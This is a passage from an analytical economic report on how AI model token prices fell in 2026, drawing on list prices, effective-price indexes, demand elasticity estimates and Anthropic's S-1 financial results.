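| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models | – |

A factor below 1 means that the cost rose, so the software result is compatible with anything from a moderate increase to a 32-fold fall. It rests on only 13 observations, although writing software is one of the main uses of expensive models. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the declines shrank to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. A customer who always switches to the best bargain therefore sees prices fall much faster than one who doesn't.

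The open-weight estimates help separate technical progress from shrinking margins, because competition among hosts makes large markups hard to sustain. Gundlach and colleagues divided the open-weight declines by the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year, and attributed the remaining threefold annual decline to better models and software. On AIME, the cost fell much faster for all models together than for open-weight models alone, which might reflect competition among companies with proprietary models, but the two intervals overlap too much to be sure.

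The same data show that the cost of running a test on newly released models stayed flat or rose. Newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length, which offset the savings. A customer content with last year's capability, however, could pay a fifth or a tenth as much.

### Do flagship prices resist the decline?

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, by Mingdeng Du of Wuhan University, tracks list prices without holding capability constant. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and defined three tiers by input price: flagship models above $5 per million tokens, mid-tier models from $0.50 to $5, and economy models below $0.50. In the fitted trends, prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models, every 1.5 years for mid-tier models and every 3.6 years for flagships. Du concludes that flagship prices, unlike the others, don't decline steadily.

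This result comes partly from defining the tiers by price. Suppose a company charges $30 for its best model one year, $10 the next and $4 the year after. The first two prices go into the flagship series, but the third goes into the mid-tier series because, by definition, a flagship price can't be below $5.

The paper also doesn't follow its own price limits for each tier. Its example of falling mid-tier prices starts with GPT-4 at $30, which it elsewhere lists as a flagship. Its fitted equation puts the typical mid-tier price at about $61 in June 2020 and $5.14 in December 2025, above the tier's $5 ceiling for the whole period. The paper therefore counts some of the steepest price declines among expensive models as mid-tier declines, while its flagship series only begins in March 2024.

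The fits are also weak. Time explains 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in mid-tier prices and 3% in flagship prices. Du takes the 3% as a sign that flagships follow different rules, but the data don't show this. The flagship series has only 12 prices, and by a standard calculation its fit is compatible with anything from a 61% annual fall to a 76% annual rise. That range includes the estimated 47% annual fall in economy prices.

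Du's explanation is that reasoning models cost more, on average 31.5 times as much as other models. That average covers four quarters with one reasoning model in each, and the quarterly ratios range from 0.5 to 83. The lowest is for DeepSeek-R1, which cost about half as much as the non-reasoning models of its quarter.

Du's estimate that a 1% higher training cost goes with a 0.43% higher price has similar problems. It rests on 18 models. The figure drops to 0.13% once Du accounts for model size and general differences between vendors, but that version has 12 models from nine vendors, which leaves very few models from the same vendor to compare.

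Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a high score fell faster than the cost of a low one. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year in their top group and 1.7-fold in the bottom group. This contradicts the idea that advanced capability stays expensive, but it is compatible with stable flagship prices. A company can keep charging $10 for its best model while it or a rival offers last year's best performance for $2.

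In May, Tunguz (2026) reviewed three years of prices in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* and found that the prices of both flagship and budget models had fallen and then risen again. Two months later, budget model prices began to fall steeply.

### The price cuts of 2026

The table shows list prices in dollars per million tokens from June to November 2026. Most come from Woolf, Willison and *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The cached rates for GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Fable 5.2 come from the companies' price pages.

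| Date | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
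| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol (promotion) | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 |
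| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |

In three months, Luna's price fell by about 90% and Sol's by 60% for input and 67% for output. The price of Anthropic's smallest model also fell by 90%, from $1 for input and $5 for output with Haiku 4.5 to $0.10 and $0.50 with Haiku 5.5. Prices for the top tier, Fable and Astra, stayed at $10 and $50 until November and then fell by only 20%.

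Cached input prices for these two models fell much further, by 80% for Fable and 60% for Astra. This made the million-token agent session described earlier 55% cheaper on Fable and 43% cheaper on Astra.

Part of the fall in Sol's price reversed an earlier increase. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint* reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April at $5 for input and $30 for output, roughly double the price of GPT-5.4, which implies that GPT-5.4 cost about $2.50 and $15. Sol's September price of $2 and $10 is about 20% lower than that for input and a third lower for output.

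The quality of the models behind the names in the table also changes. Woolf called GPT-6 Sol a "dud" but found GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later at the same price, comparable to GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the price of Astra's capability fell from $10 to $2 in 26 days, but a list of flagship prices wouldn't show this because Astra's own price didn't change.

### What customers paid per token

Two indexes of what customers pay fell by about half in 2026. The LLM Token Expenditure Index from Silicon Data, a company that tracks computing prices, fell 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to under $1 in October, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). An index from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, covers what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. It fell 48% from its peak of $1.22 in late February. Woolf reproduces similar figures from software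 company Vercel's AI gateway, where the cost per token fell 57% between April and October.

Silicon Data and Ramp both measure their declines from the highest point on record, which makes the declines look as large as possible. YipitData, a market research firm that tracks about 150 trillion tokens a month, found that effective API prices fell only 6% between the start of the year and the end of May. Ramp's figures also depend on the starting month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes a 41% decline, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. But Ramp's *AI token cost for businesses* gives an average of $0.72 for April, which would make the decline from April to September about 6%. The two averages may use different weights.

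The choice of weights can change a price index several-fold. Suppose customers buy 1 million tokens from a model priced at $10 per million and 20 million from one priced at $0.50, spending $10 on each. The average price per million tokens is $0.95 if weighted by tokens and $5.25 if weighted by spending. The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) weights list prices by spending and ignores caching. It stood at $5.11 on October 22, when Silicon Data's index was below $1. The Grid also reports daily spending of $32.0 million on 28.1 trillion tokens, or $1.14 per million, so weighting seems to explain most of the gap. Silicon Data's index covers more than 400 models. Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, calls it an expenditure-weighted average, but Phillips calls it volume-weighted, which fits its low level better.

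#### Caching

Effective prices are far below list prices mainly because of caching. GPT-5.5's list prices per million tokens were $5 for fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output, but in April the businesses in Ramp's data paid an average of $1.42. Without discounts, more than 80% of their tokens must have been cached reads, because a share of 80% would give that average only if none of the tokens were output. Businesses paid more, $2.31, for the much older GPT-4o despite its lower list price, probably because they use it for short requests with little text to reuse.

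An increase in caching can by itself lower the effective price substantially. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. If customers' tokens are 80% cached input, 15% fresh input and 5% output, they pay an average of $0.96 per million. If the cached share rises to 90% and fresh input falls to 5%, they pay $0.78, which is 19% less. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, told Phillips that longer agent sessions were pushing the average down in this way. Ramp's index may be especially sensitive to this, since Kharazian noted in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that its data on token use lean somewhat towards technology firms, which are likely to run more agents.

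#### The mix of models

Customers also moved to cheaper models. In Ramp's data, the share of tokens going to Opus, Fable and Sol fell from 53% at its August peak to 45% in September. This shift can explain only a limited part of the price decline. It would lower the average price by 8% if those three models cost three times as much as the others, and by 15% even if the others were free. The September share was still higher than at the start of July, so the shift can't explain any decline over the whole summer. Moves within each group, such as from Fable to Opus, could add to the effect.

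The average price also depends on each company's share of tokens. By early September, OpenAI's effective price was 48 cents and Anthropic's was 90 cents, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Shifting ten percentage points of tokens from Anthropic to OpenAI therefore lowers the average by about 4 cents. But since August 1, OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% and Anthropic's 22%, so most of the decline in the average came from lower effective prices at each company.

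Cuts to list prices explain much of this for OpenAI. It cut the prices of Luna and Terra two days before August began and the price of Sol three weeks later. Anthropic's only large cut in those weeks was to Fable's cached rate on September 1. Unless that cut had an unusually large effect within days, Anthropic's customers must have been choosing cheaper models or caching more.

Measuring each effect separately would require an index with a fixed mix of models and token types, much as a consumer price index follows a fixed basket of goods. The evidence suggests that list-price cuts and caching affected Ramp's index more than the move away from frontier models. Changes in the mix can affect Silicon Data's index more, because it also counts customers who leave OpenAI and Anthropic for cheaper open-weight models.

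### Cheaper serving

OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to efficiency. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company used Sol to rewrite the software that runs the models, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%. Sol also ran experiments that raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. If the second gain came on top of the first, the cost of serving a token fell by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.7).

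A 30% fall in serving cost would cover Terra's 20% price cut but not Luna's 80% cut. If Luna's serving cost fell by 30% and the new price still covers it, serving Luna originally cost no more than 29% of its launch price. So either Luna launched with a very wide margin, or OpenAI made larger savings that it didn't quantify, or it now sells Luna at a loss. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices in the market are below serving cost, though outsiders can't check this for Luna.

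The pattern of the cuts is also hard to explain by cost alone. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, and left Sol's price unchanged. OpenAI described improvements in how it serves GPT-5.6, but equal savings across the three models would have produced more equal cuts.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that costs for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, costs would fall by about 31% in the 88 days between the launches of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Luna. Luna's price fell by 90% in that time and Sol's by at least 60%. Technical progress may have sped up since 2025, but it would have to be several times faster to account for these cuts. Du attributes almost all of the long-run fall in costs to software and model design, but that estimate is a residual that includes everything hardware doesn't explain, so thinner margins would count as technical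 progress.

### Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic

The timing suggests that rivalry played a large part. Companies used to lower prices mostly by releasing new models, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model in their data whose price changed after release. But in 2026 OpenAI cut the prices of three existing models in less than four weeks. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that the first two cuts came only three weeks after launch. OpenAI was also responding to its customers. When the company released GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had "heard enterprises on their concerns about AI costs", as *Better Call Sol the Workhorse* reported.

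Woolf calls the sequence of cuts a "clear tit-for-tat". On September 22, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at a lower price than Opus 5, and about an hour later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price of its predecessor. OpenAI could not have developed its response from scratch in an hour, but each company could have expected the other to cut prices.

The companies often chose identical prices. Fable and Astra both cost $10 and $50, and then both dropped to $8 and $40 within eight days of each other. Luna, Haiku and Ember also ended up at the same price. These models are very unlikely to cost the same to serve, so the companies were probably watching one another's prices. In simple price competition, though, one company would have undercut the other by charging, for example, $7.99 instead of $8. Perhaps they expected a lower price to provoke another cut, or competed on quality and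 cached rates instead.

Anthropic's effective price also stayed above OpenAI's throughout the year and was at times almost double. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", though he thought this was weakening. A more expensive mix of models could explain part of the difference.

### Open-weight competitors

The best evidence for pressure from open-weight models comes from the cheaper models. When Luna launched in June, it cost seven times as much for input and 21 times as much for output as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which had been on sale for two months. OpenAI published a chart with the July cuts comparing models by quality and cost per task, and Woolf observes that without its 80% cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro. In September, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, pointed out that Luna was now cheaper than some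 Chinese open-weight models, as Roytburg reported.

Still, OpenAI knew DeepSeek's prices when it launched Luna at $1, so those prices alone don't explain why it cut Luna's price five weeks later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the parameters of its Kimi K3 model three days before the cut, but K3 is a very large model that cost $3 and $15 and hardly competed with Luna. Perhaps OpenAI cut the price because Luna was selling badly.

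Even after the September cut, Luna costs more than V4 Flash for some kinds of work. Its input price of $0.10 is lower than DeepSeek's launch price, but its cached rate of $0.01 is more than three times DeepSeek's $0.0028. The agent session with 97% cached reads costs about 1.7 cents on Luna and 0.8 cents on V4 Flash.

In Ramp's data, only 6.4% of businesses that spend money on AI use open-weight models. This is probably an overestimate, because Ramp counts customers of routing platforms that also sell proprietary models. Steve Hou of Silicon Data gave open-weight models a larger role and told Phillips that customers were routing work to them. The two firms follow different customers, so both could be right. But Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers leaving for DeepSeek can't lower it directly. It still fell almost as much as Silicon Data's, though from an earlier peak.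 Open-weight models may have pushed prices down mainly because customers could threaten to switch to them, as in the economic models described earlier.

Kimi K3 also shows that open-weight models don't always become cheap immediately. OpenRouter offered it from seven providers as soon as the parameters were released, and most charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. Simple price competition would have pushed prices lower. The licence may have discouraged competition, because hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot. K3 may also have been expensive to run, since it has 2.8 trillion parameters.

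Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on October 23 at $2 and $10, with its parameters due in November. Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. It came too late to cause the September cuts, and its price matched the one OpenAI had already set for Sol. It could have contributed to the 20% cuts to Fable and Astra in November, since it outscored both at a fifth of their price.

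However, OpenAI and Anthropic had put the same pressure on their own top models. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at less than half the price of Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price, performed about as well in Woolf's experience. In the earlier example with programmers and casual users, a monopolist would withhold a cheaper model that good, but Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and priced it below its predecessor.

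## How customers respond when prices change

A price cut raises a company's revenue only if customers buy enough extra tokens. Economists describe the response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is *ε* at every price, then

new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − *ε*).

Halving the price raises revenue by 41% if the elasticity is 1.5, leaves it unchanged if the elasticity is 1, and lowers it by 29% if the elasticity is 0.5.

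A price cut that leaves revenue unchanged still lowers profit, because the extra tokens cost money to serve. The company in the earlier example sells 10 trillion tokens a day at $4 per million and spends $2 per million to serve them. The table shows what happens if it lowers its price to $3.

| Elasticity | Tokens a day | Revenue a day | Revenue minus serving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 10 trillion | $40.0 million | $20.0 million |
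| 0.55 | 11.7 trillion | $35.1 million | $11.7 million |
| 1.00 | 13.3 trillion | $40.0 million | $13.3 million |
| 1.11 | 13.8 trillion | $41.3 million | $13.8 million |
| 2.41 | 20.0 trillion | $60.0 million | $20.0 million |

Demand must have an elasticity of about 2.4 for the company to earn as much as it did before the price cut, unless its serving costs also fall. The values 0.55 and 1.11 are estimates from a real market.

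### Estimates from OpenRouter

Demirer and colleagues collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter, which served over 100 trillion tokens in 2025. Several hosts often sell the same open-weight model there at different prices, so they could measure how a host's sales varied with its price. Comparing hosts of one model avoids underestimating how sensitive customers are to price. A comparison across different models would underestimate it because good models tend to be both expensive and popular.

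The estimated elasticity is 0.55 across all the models in the sample, but 1.08 among hosts of the same model. The preferred estimate, 1.11, also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. Its standard error is 0.22, giving a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. Because that interval includes 1, the elasticity at which a small price change leaves revenue unchanged, it is unclear even with 32,539 observations whether a host gains or loses revenue by cutting its price.

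The elasticity for the whole market should be lower. A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts, but if they all cut their prices equally, the only gain is new use. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that the Jevons paradox applies in the short run. Under the paradox, when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Phillips reported that investors worried about falling token prices have often taken comfort from this idea.

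An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for hosts selling the same model. By the standard formula, a seller facing that elasticity would maximize profit by charging about ten times its serving cost (1.11 ÷ 0.11). Hosts probably charge much less than that, which suggests they expect customers to respond more over several months than over a few days. Demirer and colleagues also expect a larger response in the long run, because firms need time to decide how much to use AI. However, when customers don't pick a host, OpenRouter's software chooses one partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than customers.

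The method doesn't work for proprietary models, because different hosts charge nearly the same price for them and rarely change it. Prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for proprietary models and 10.5% for open-weight ones, weighted by use. The study therefore has no reliable estimate of price elasticity for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

### Use and spending in 2026

The price cuts of 2026 are a rougher test of those models. According to the chart that Woolf reproduces, customers of Vercel's gateway paid 43% as much per token in October as in April, but their total spending rose, so they must have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens (1 ÷ 0.433).

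Token use among Ramp's customers rose in August and September while spending stayed flat, which Kharazian told Phillips had not happened before. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in October, while token spending rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. These figures imply that businesses bought 27% to 29% more tokens. If the price decline caused the entire increase, the elasticity was between 1.02 and 1.09.

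That is close to the OpenRouter estimate, but probably by coincidence, because businesses were already buying more AI for other reasons. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* found that average monthly token spending rose 13-fold from January 2025 to January 2026, or about 24% a month. If use would have grown by 15% in October without a price change, the elasticity was only about 0.45.

Caching also makes customers' response to prices look larger. Suppose a business uses 10 million tokens at an average of $1 per million, then switches to longer agent sessions, which add 10 million cached tokens at $0.10 per million. Its average price falls 45%, its use doubles and its bill rises 10%. Anyone calculating an elasticity from those totals would get about 1.2, although no price has changed.

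Some evidence suggests new kinds of use. Customer service departments accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June, though engineering still accounted for 72%. Kharazian expects customer service work to rely on fast, inexpensive models, and the price of OpenAI's smallest model fell by about 90% over the same period. Lower prices may have made customer service agents affordable, but the models also improved.

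Fixed budgets may explain why total spending hardly moved. A company that spends a fixed amount on tokens has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it buys twice as many when the price halves. Uber capped employees' use after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of token use because employees were running throwaway tasks to climb it. Closing it could reduce token use regardless of price.

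Staff time may also limit demand. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, a letter by Stevens and Kharazian (2026), reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its 6.5% share of card transactions. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday's share would be about 14%. The letter concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. If so, cheaper tokens will increase use less than they would with fully autonomous agents, though an employee can still run several agents at once or give one a longer task.

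A small number of firms largely determine how revenue responds to price changes. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. The median firm in this group spent $10,200 per employee on AI in October, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Halving prices would save the median firm overall about $8 per employee a month, which gives it little reason to reorganise its work.

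The monthly figures for the top 1% are also unreliable. Kharazian's October figure was 9% higher than September's, which implies about $9,400 for September. Ramp's August figure was $7,205, so spending per employee in this group apparently rose 30% in September, while total token spending was flat. Ramp warns that the estimate is volatile, and had already revised July's figure from about $7,400 to about $8,000.

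### Whose behaviour the data describe

Open-weight models accounted for about 25% of tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. Only 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp used open-weight or Chinese models in the summer of 2026, and that figure is probably too high because of how Ramp identifies such use.

Part of this gap arises because OpenRouter's figure is a share of tokens and Ramp's is a share of firms. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than proprietary models with similar benchmark scores. If every open-weight token on OpenRouter were 90% cheaper than the average proprietary one, a 25% share of tokens would be only about 3% of spending.

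The customers also differ. OpenRouter mainly serves app developers, many of them at startups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. These customers can switch models easily, and many probably joined for that reason, since a developer who is happy with a single model has less reason to pay the 5.5% fee on credits. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at the same time. Vercel's gateway also gives developers access to many models, so its users may be similarly willing to switch.

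Ramp's data come from American businesses that use its cards and bill-payment service. An earlier sample included more than 70,000 businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, and the number was above 85,000 by November, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Many are ordinary firms that spend very little on AI. Ramp looks for use of open-weight models in payments to routing platforms, so it would miss a firm that runs such a model on its own servers.

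Large companies with negotiated contracts are harder to study. Demirer and colleagues used Microsoft Azure records from July 2023 to June 2025, which probably include more established firms. In any month, more than half of the firms used only one model, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use. This may not reflect loyalty, because OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time. A firm that also used Claude through Amazon would still appear in these records to use a single model.

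Contracts can also delay the response to a price cut. Suppose a company has committed to spend $1 million over a year. When the price falls, the company gets more tokens for the same money, and its spending may not change until it renews. If many of Ramp's largest customers have such contracts, flat spending in the months after a price cut is weak evidence of what they will pay next year.

### Does the best model keep its premium?

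Some observers think AI models have become interchangeable. Roytburg compared the way businesses were starting to pay for tokens to the markets for salt and wheat. Woolf pointed out that a programmer can try a new model by changing a setting, which makes it hard for AI companies to keep their customers. If they are right, customers should move to whichever company cuts its price, price differences between companies should shrink, and the most expensive models should receive a smaller share of spending.

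PitchBook argued in July that buyers pay for reliability. It estimated the cost of completing a typical business task, counting $17 of an employee's time for every failed attempt. An attempt costs $0.60 in tokens with Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.13 with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. PitchBook assumed that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, so a completed task costs

($0.60 + 0.10 × $17) ÷ 0.90 = $2.56 with Opus, and

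($0.13 + 0.25 × $17) ÷ 0.75 = $5.83 with Muse Spark.

Halving the token price of Opus would lower the total cost of using it by only 13%, because most of that cost is the employee's time. If PitchBook is right, customers should respond more to a new, more reliable model than to a price cut, and the best models should keep their price premium and their share of spending.

PitchBook's ranking of Opus as the best value depends on success rates that it assumed and didn't measure. If Muse Spark succeeded 88% of the time, it would be cheaper than Opus. PitchBook assumed that rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and calculated a cost of $2.62 per task. At 90%, the same rate as Opus, Gemini would cost $2.18 and be clearly cheaper. The general argument that failures are expensive doesn't depend on these assumptions.

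Early in 2026, customers moved towards Anthropic, the more expensive company. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) used Ramp data to show that Anthropic's share of spending by first-time AI buyers rose from 40% in early December to over 73% by mid-March. By May, more businesses were paying Anthropic than OpenAI, as Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported, although Anthropic's effective price was higher all year. Ramp's *Spring 2026 business spending report* (2026) listed the commoditisation of AI among predictions that had not come true.

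The price difference between the companies didn't shrink in the summer either. Going by the declines Roytburg reported, Anthropic's effective price was about 1.5 times OpenAI's on August 1 and 1.9 times by early September. If customers had thought the models were identical, Anthropic could hardly have kept such a premium. But Roytburg also reported that OpenAI was winning a growing share of tokens because of its lower prices, so some customers were responding to the difference.

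Kharazian told Phillips that "billions of dollars of business spend" could shift between providers from one month to the next when a new model came out. Many customers don't need to open a new account to switch. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least half of those buying AI paid both companies. SpaceXAI's share rose from 4.1% to 6.3% that month without any decline at the other two, so most of its new customers seem to have added a supplier rather than replaced one.

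Kharazian linked these shifts to new models, but in 2026 new models often came with lower prices, which makes the two causes hard to separate. Releases in 2025 are easier to interpret because proprietary prices were more stable. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed little. Claude 4 Sonnet cost almost the same as 3.7 and also took users mainly from its predecessor. At least in the 20 days after each launch, many customers seem to have wanted a better Claude rather than the cheapest adequate model.

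That loyalty protected Anthropic only briefly. Its share of OpenRouter tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025. Google's share rose above 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took customers from both companies in late August. None of the ten leading models in December existed in February.

The price customers pay also varies by type of work. In late 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. PitchBook's argument would predict a higher price for legal work, where mistakes can be very expensive. Perhaps much of the legal work on OpenRouter is simple, such as sorting documents, and mistakes in it cost little.

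Businesses were cautious about the most expensive model of the summer, Claude Fable 5. Kharazian found that in about its first month it accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI were 25% and 23%. He concluded that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay for better performance. But these figures imply that Fable's tokens cost about twice as much on average as Anthropic's other tokens, so businesses paid a large premium for some of their work. They were also comparing Fable with Opus, which PitchBook considered the best value on the market.

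As a test of its own view, PitchBook said the market would be in a price war if OpenAI or Anthropic cut its flagship price by 15% or more before August 31. OpenAI's temporary price cut to Sol on August 21 passed that threshold, and PitchBook had named Sol as the model OpenAI used to defend its premium. PitchBook had put a 70% probability on Anthropic holding its price. Anthropic held its price until the deadline but made cuts in September.

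Customers kept spending most of their money on the strongest models despite the price cuts. Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September, according to Kharazian. This fits PitchBook's claim that buyers value capability, but the price cuts don't fit its prediction that sellers could hold their prices. By October, a business that kept using the best models could pay much less than in June. Small models seem to be poor substitutes for the strongest ones in much of this work, while the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be close enough substitutes for each other to bring prices down.

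## What company accounts show about recovering costs

Suppose a company takes in $10 billion in a year from a model that cost $5 billion to develop the year before. In the same year, it spends $4 billion serving the model and $9 billion developing a successor. The company makes $6 billion from serving the model, which covers the model's development cost and leaves $1 billion, but it loses $3 billion for the year because of its spending on the successor.

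Arguments about whether AI is profitable often mix up three questions: whether an answer sells for more than it costs to serve, whether a model repays its own development (the break-even condition from the start of this report), and whether the company makes a profit while it develops the next model. Published accounts directly show only the third, because companies generally record research spending when it happens rather than spreading it over the life of the model. Answering the first two requires dividing costs between serving and development, and between one model and the next.

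### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, contains the most detailed public accounts of a frontier AI company. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* ("compute" means computing capacity).

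The table gives the results in billions of dollars. They come from Rijo, Sacra's *Anthropic*, and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The first-quarter figures for compute, operating result and adjusted margin come from subtracting later quarters' figures from those for longer periods. The quarterly accounts are unaudited.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
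|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.73 | about 3.4 | about 72% | −1.67 | about −12% |
| Second quarter | 11.56 | about 5.6 | 48% | +0.97 | 19% |
| Third quarter | 16.96 | 9.86 | 58% | −0.57 | 15% |
| Nine months | 33.24 | 18.81 | 57% | −1.26 | about 12% |

In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% and its compute by about 64%, which produced an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47% and compute by about 78%, and the company lost $567 million.

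Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on two items. One was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. It didn't give the difference, but a 13% premium would explain the whole loss, since the same capacity would then have cost $4.4 billion under multi-year contracts. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, almost the same margin as in the second quarter.

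The adjusted margin leaves out donations, pay in shares and some other items. It fell from 19% to 15%, so the more expensive compute did hurt the business. But the choice of measure can decide whether a forecast looks right. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted a third-quarter profit above $1 billion. Anthropic's operating profit fell about $1.6 billion short of that figure, while its adjusted profit exceeded it by about $1.5 billion.

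Net losses were far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but they are a poor measure of the cost of AI. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares. As its shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. These revaluations made up $21.9 billion of the third-quarter loss. They used no cash, and Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable based on its cash flow in the first half. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, was less impressed, noting that Anthropic earned $1.1 billion in interest on its cash in those six months, more than it lost on operations.

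Price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is only about 3% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, but slightly more than the operating loss. The figure understates the effect of the year's price cuts because most came late. Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5.5 eight days before the quarter ended and Fable 5.2 in November.

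### Does an answer sell for more than it costs to serve?

Anthropic took in $1.72 in revenue in the third quarter for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, leaving 42% of revenue after those costs. Sacra warns that this ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells. The compute figure includes training new models as well as serving customers, as Lorica (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO*.

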